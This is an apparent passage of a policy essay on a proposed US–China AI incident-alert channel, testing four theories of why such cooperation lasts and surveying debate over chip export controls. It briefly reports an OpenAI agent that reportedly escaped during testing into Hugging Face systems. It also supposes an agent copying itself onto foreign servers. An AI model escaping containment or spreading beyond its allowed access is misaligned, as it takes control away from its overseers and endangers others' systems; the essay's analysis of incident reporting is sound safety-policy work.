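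The two countries have begun to learn from incidents. Xiao describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese open-source model helped to contain it. Building a stronger test environment after such an escape would be what Nye called simple learning. Complex learning would require officials to accept a slower race because they had concluded that speed made accidents more likely. The American testing scheme is voluntary, so it is at most a small step toward complex learning. China has mandatory testing, but Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, traces its early rules to the control of online information.

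Regime theory therefore predicts that the channel will survive a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan, at least for warnings about criminals and terrorists. It predicts that the channel will be much less protected if one government accuses the other of an AI-run cyberattack, because that crisis would involve the activity the channel covers.

The theory would be wrong if an AI accident hurt both countries, both leaders treated it as a common danger and believed each other, and one of them still closed the channel because of a dispute over Taiwan.

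### Separating safety from capability

A functionalist would ask whether specialists can discuss AI incidents without making the other country's AI more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of sharing safety work. Sharing might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a back door in shared software.

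They apply these risks to four areas of work:

- **Verification** means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It can be fairly safe if inspectors only confirm facts both sides already know, although visits to data centres might reveal other secrets.
- **Protocols** are agreed procedures, including standards for reporting incidents. They mostly write down existing knowledge, so they reveal little.
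- **Infrastructure** includes shared computers and software, which a rival could also use to build more powerful models.
- **Evaluations** test what a model can do. Testers often have to draw out its best performance, and their methods can then improve the model. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

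Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations. They base this on expert reasoning about risks, not on measurements of what happened when rivals cooperated, and they do not weigh the benefits of each area. They also warn that protocols can become more political than research because protocols may bind people to act.

By this ranking, the easier part of the proposed channel is agreeing on a definition of an incident and a standard form for reporting one, which officials could do without revealing much. Completing the form after a real incident would be harder. Suppose an American company's agent escapes and starts copying itself onto Chinese servers. A notice listing the affected servers would help China contain the agent. If the notice also explained the previously unknown software flaw the agent used, it would help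 China's engineers repair the flaw, but it would also help China's hackers exploit it elsewhere.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Hatz summarises work by Jeffrey Ding, who found that more complex safety technologies require closer cooperation and more trust. Much of modern AI safety is likely to involve these more complex technologies.

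The other functionalist conditions are only partly in place. AI has no equivalent of the collision regulations that both navies knew before 1972. China has an official framework that grades AI risks, and the OECD has a common format for incident reports, but Washington and Beijing have not adopted a single standard. They could also gain by withholding some of the work. If American specialists were ahead in testing, Washington could punish Beijing by cancelling the review. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who valued the talks partly for what they might reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

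Functionalism therefore predicts that a crisis will damage the technical review before it damages the notices. The governments might postpone the meeting, or limit it to definitions and forms, while still warning each other about dangerous incidents. If they stopped the warnings but kept holding detailed sessions on testing, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

### Owners and opponents

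The channel needs an agency in each country that runs it, benefits from it and can continue it without new approval. Neither government seems to have one. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand advanced models have little power and those with power lack the expertise.

The best technical candidate on the American side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests companies' models by voluntary agreement. The channel would give it more work and a stronger claim to funding. But CAISI is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. The State Department runs the American end of the nuclear risk-reduction link and knows how to handle urgent notices, but it doesn't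 test AI models. Bessent has the president's support but only a small staff for AI.

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of research institutes that does not itself test models. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services and has good access to senior leaders, while the foreign ministry handles diplomacy but cannot direct the agencies that control the technology. Karson and Koh suggest pairing the Cyberspace Administration and the foreign ministry with the State Department and CAISI. That would combine expertise and authority, but would require four organisations to agree.

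If four offices in each country must approve a meeting, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, all eight will agree only about 66 per cent of the time. American intelligence agencies might object to revealing what a model can do, and Chinese security agencies might object to admitting a failure. Even without a formal veto, companies could block reports by keeping incidents to themselves, especially if they feared lawsuits or losing customers.

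Earlier US–China hotlines show why authority to respond matters. American calls after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision near Hainan went unanswered, according to Karson and Koh, and the military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Ruhl's example from 2020 is more encouraging. The Americans reportedly used the military link to assure worried Chinese officers that the United States was not planning an attack.

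Karson and Koh recommend putting the AI channel in civilian hands because they think military channels are especially vulnerable to political disputes. That might help, but in August 2022 China also suspended climate talks, which civilians ran.

On this evidence, bureaucratic politics makes the most pessimistic of the four predictions. The channel could lapse without any crisis when Bessent or He Lifeng leaves office, much as the Geneva dialogue lapsed after Biden left. A permanent staff with its own budget would make the channel more likely to survive. The theory would fail a clear test if the notices and yearly reviews continued on schedule after both men left, even though neither government had given the channel to an agency.

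### Seeing and answering breaches

Tit-for-tat needs repeated dealings, breaches the other side can see, and a way to respond without involving other disputes. A yearly review would provide repeated dealings, but breaches would be much harder to see.

Suppose the United States learns from journalists that China failed to report a serious incident. It had previously thought there was a 20 per cent chance that China was hiding incidents deliberately. If Chinese companies tell their government about only 40 per cent of incidents, an honest government would still miss 60 per cent. A government that was hiding incidents would report none. The chance that China is cheating, given its silence, is then

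0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.29.

The missing report therefore raises American suspicion only from 20 to 29 per cent. If strict laws led Chinese companies to notice 95 per cent of incidents and report 95 per cent of those, an honest government would miss only about 10 per cent, and a missing report would raise suspicion from 20 to about 72 per cent. Domestic reporting laws would therefore make cheating easier to recognise as well as increase the number of notices.

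Responding in kind is also awkward. If China hid an incident and the United States withheld its next warning in return, China might mistake an American accident for an attack. Giving a less detailed presentation at the yearly review would be a safer punishment.

The governments have made some effort to keep chips and safety separate. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the September talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that subject. Xiao fears that disputes over technology outside the talks could undermine the dialogue. She mentions American limits on Chinese robots and a Chinese warning about an alleged back door in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

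If both governments follow specific reciprocity, the channel should survive new chip restrictions because China will respond with its own trade or technology measures. Suspected cheating within the channel is a greater danger. Notices would probably become shorter and later, and recovery would be slow because neither side could easily prove its honesty.

One forgiven breach would be consistent with this prediction, since players in the Harvard experiment often forgave one too. But tit-for-tat could not explain why a government would keep sending full reports for years while repeatedly catching its rival hiding incidents.

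### Events that would separate the explanations

Some events would reveal little. If relations stay friendly and the channel works, all four explanations can claim a success. Four other events would be more useful:

| Event | Security regime | Functionalism | Bureaucratic politics | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US tightens chip controls | Channel continues | Notices continue, review may suffer | At risk, because trade officials lead the talks | Channel continues, China responds on trade or technology |
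| Bessent and He both leave office | Channel continues | Channel continues | Channel probably lapses | Channel continues |
| One side proves that the other hid an incident | Expectations weaken | Specialists discuss the cause | Depends on whether an agency defends the channel | The other side cuts its own reporting |
| A cyberattack of unknown origin hits one country | Channel is poorly insulated | Specialists struggle, because any answer assigns blame | Senior officials take over | False accusations may cause retaliation |

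A change of personnel would test the bureaucratic politics explanation most clearly, provided that the new officials did not also change the government's view of AI risk. Chip controls would be a less conclusive test, because if China suspended the channel in response, it might be using issue linkage, or He Lifeng might simply have cancelled all his meetings with Bessent.

### The dispute over linking AI talks to chips

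American policy writers disagree about how the talks should relate to export controls, partly because they have different explanations for why cooperation lasts.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want to keep export controls, policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They propose regular exchanges among technical specialists, in which neither country's safety measures depend on concessions from the other. Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". He expects each country to reduce AI risks for its own security, and thinks Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for chips.

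This position relies mainly on functionalism, because it assumes that specialists can keep safety separate from the contest over technology. It also draws on regime theory's idea that both governments already have reasons to want safety. Sheehan most wants the countries to share methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, but Bucknall and colleagues place this among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. He recognises the problem and suggests discussing broader approaches if the details are too risky. Beijing may also refuse to separate safety from the wider contest, as it seems to have done in 2024, and Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

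McGuire would also keep export controls out of the meetings, but he would tighten them at the same time. He estimates that stricter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then have more to fear from American AI, and so more reason to accept limits on both countries and keep its promises. Others might use chips as a reward. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described an option for the Trump administration to make separate deals with governments, using chip exports as leverage.

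Both approaches rely on issue linkage, and McGuire's also depends on the fear of reprisal that sustains reciprocity. Game theory gives them some support, but linking issues makes a deal more vulnerable to crises, and hostility did not regularly make the great powers more cooperative during the Cold War. Nuclear history is also discouraging. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the Soviet Union rejected an early American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the superpowers could agree on non-proliferation only once each was vulnerable to the other.

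Stricter controls may also produce less leverage than McGuire expects. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that one of those companies, DeepSeek, still released a strong, cheap model. McGuire would answer that the existing controls are full of loopholes. His argument is mainly about agreements that would limit what China builds. An incident channel demands much less of China, so it may not need the same pressure.

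A third group wants talks without formal commitments. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that a country could sign an AI agreement and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did after signing the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. Outsiders can't check whether an AI laboratory is obeying a treaty as easily as they can count battleships. This group accepts the logic of reciprocity but concludes that an AI agreement would lack one of its main conditions, visible breaches.

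R Street's objection is strong against limits on AI development but weaker against an incident channel. The Cold War hotline, which R Street holds up as a good model of communication without constraint, was set up by a signed memorandum that placed duties on both governments. Karson and Koh's proposal is closer to the actual hotline. Notices would be voluntary, but both governments would formally recognise the channel, fund it and use it regularly for routine messages. Neither government could be sure that the other had reported every incident, but each would quickly know if the other had stopped answering.
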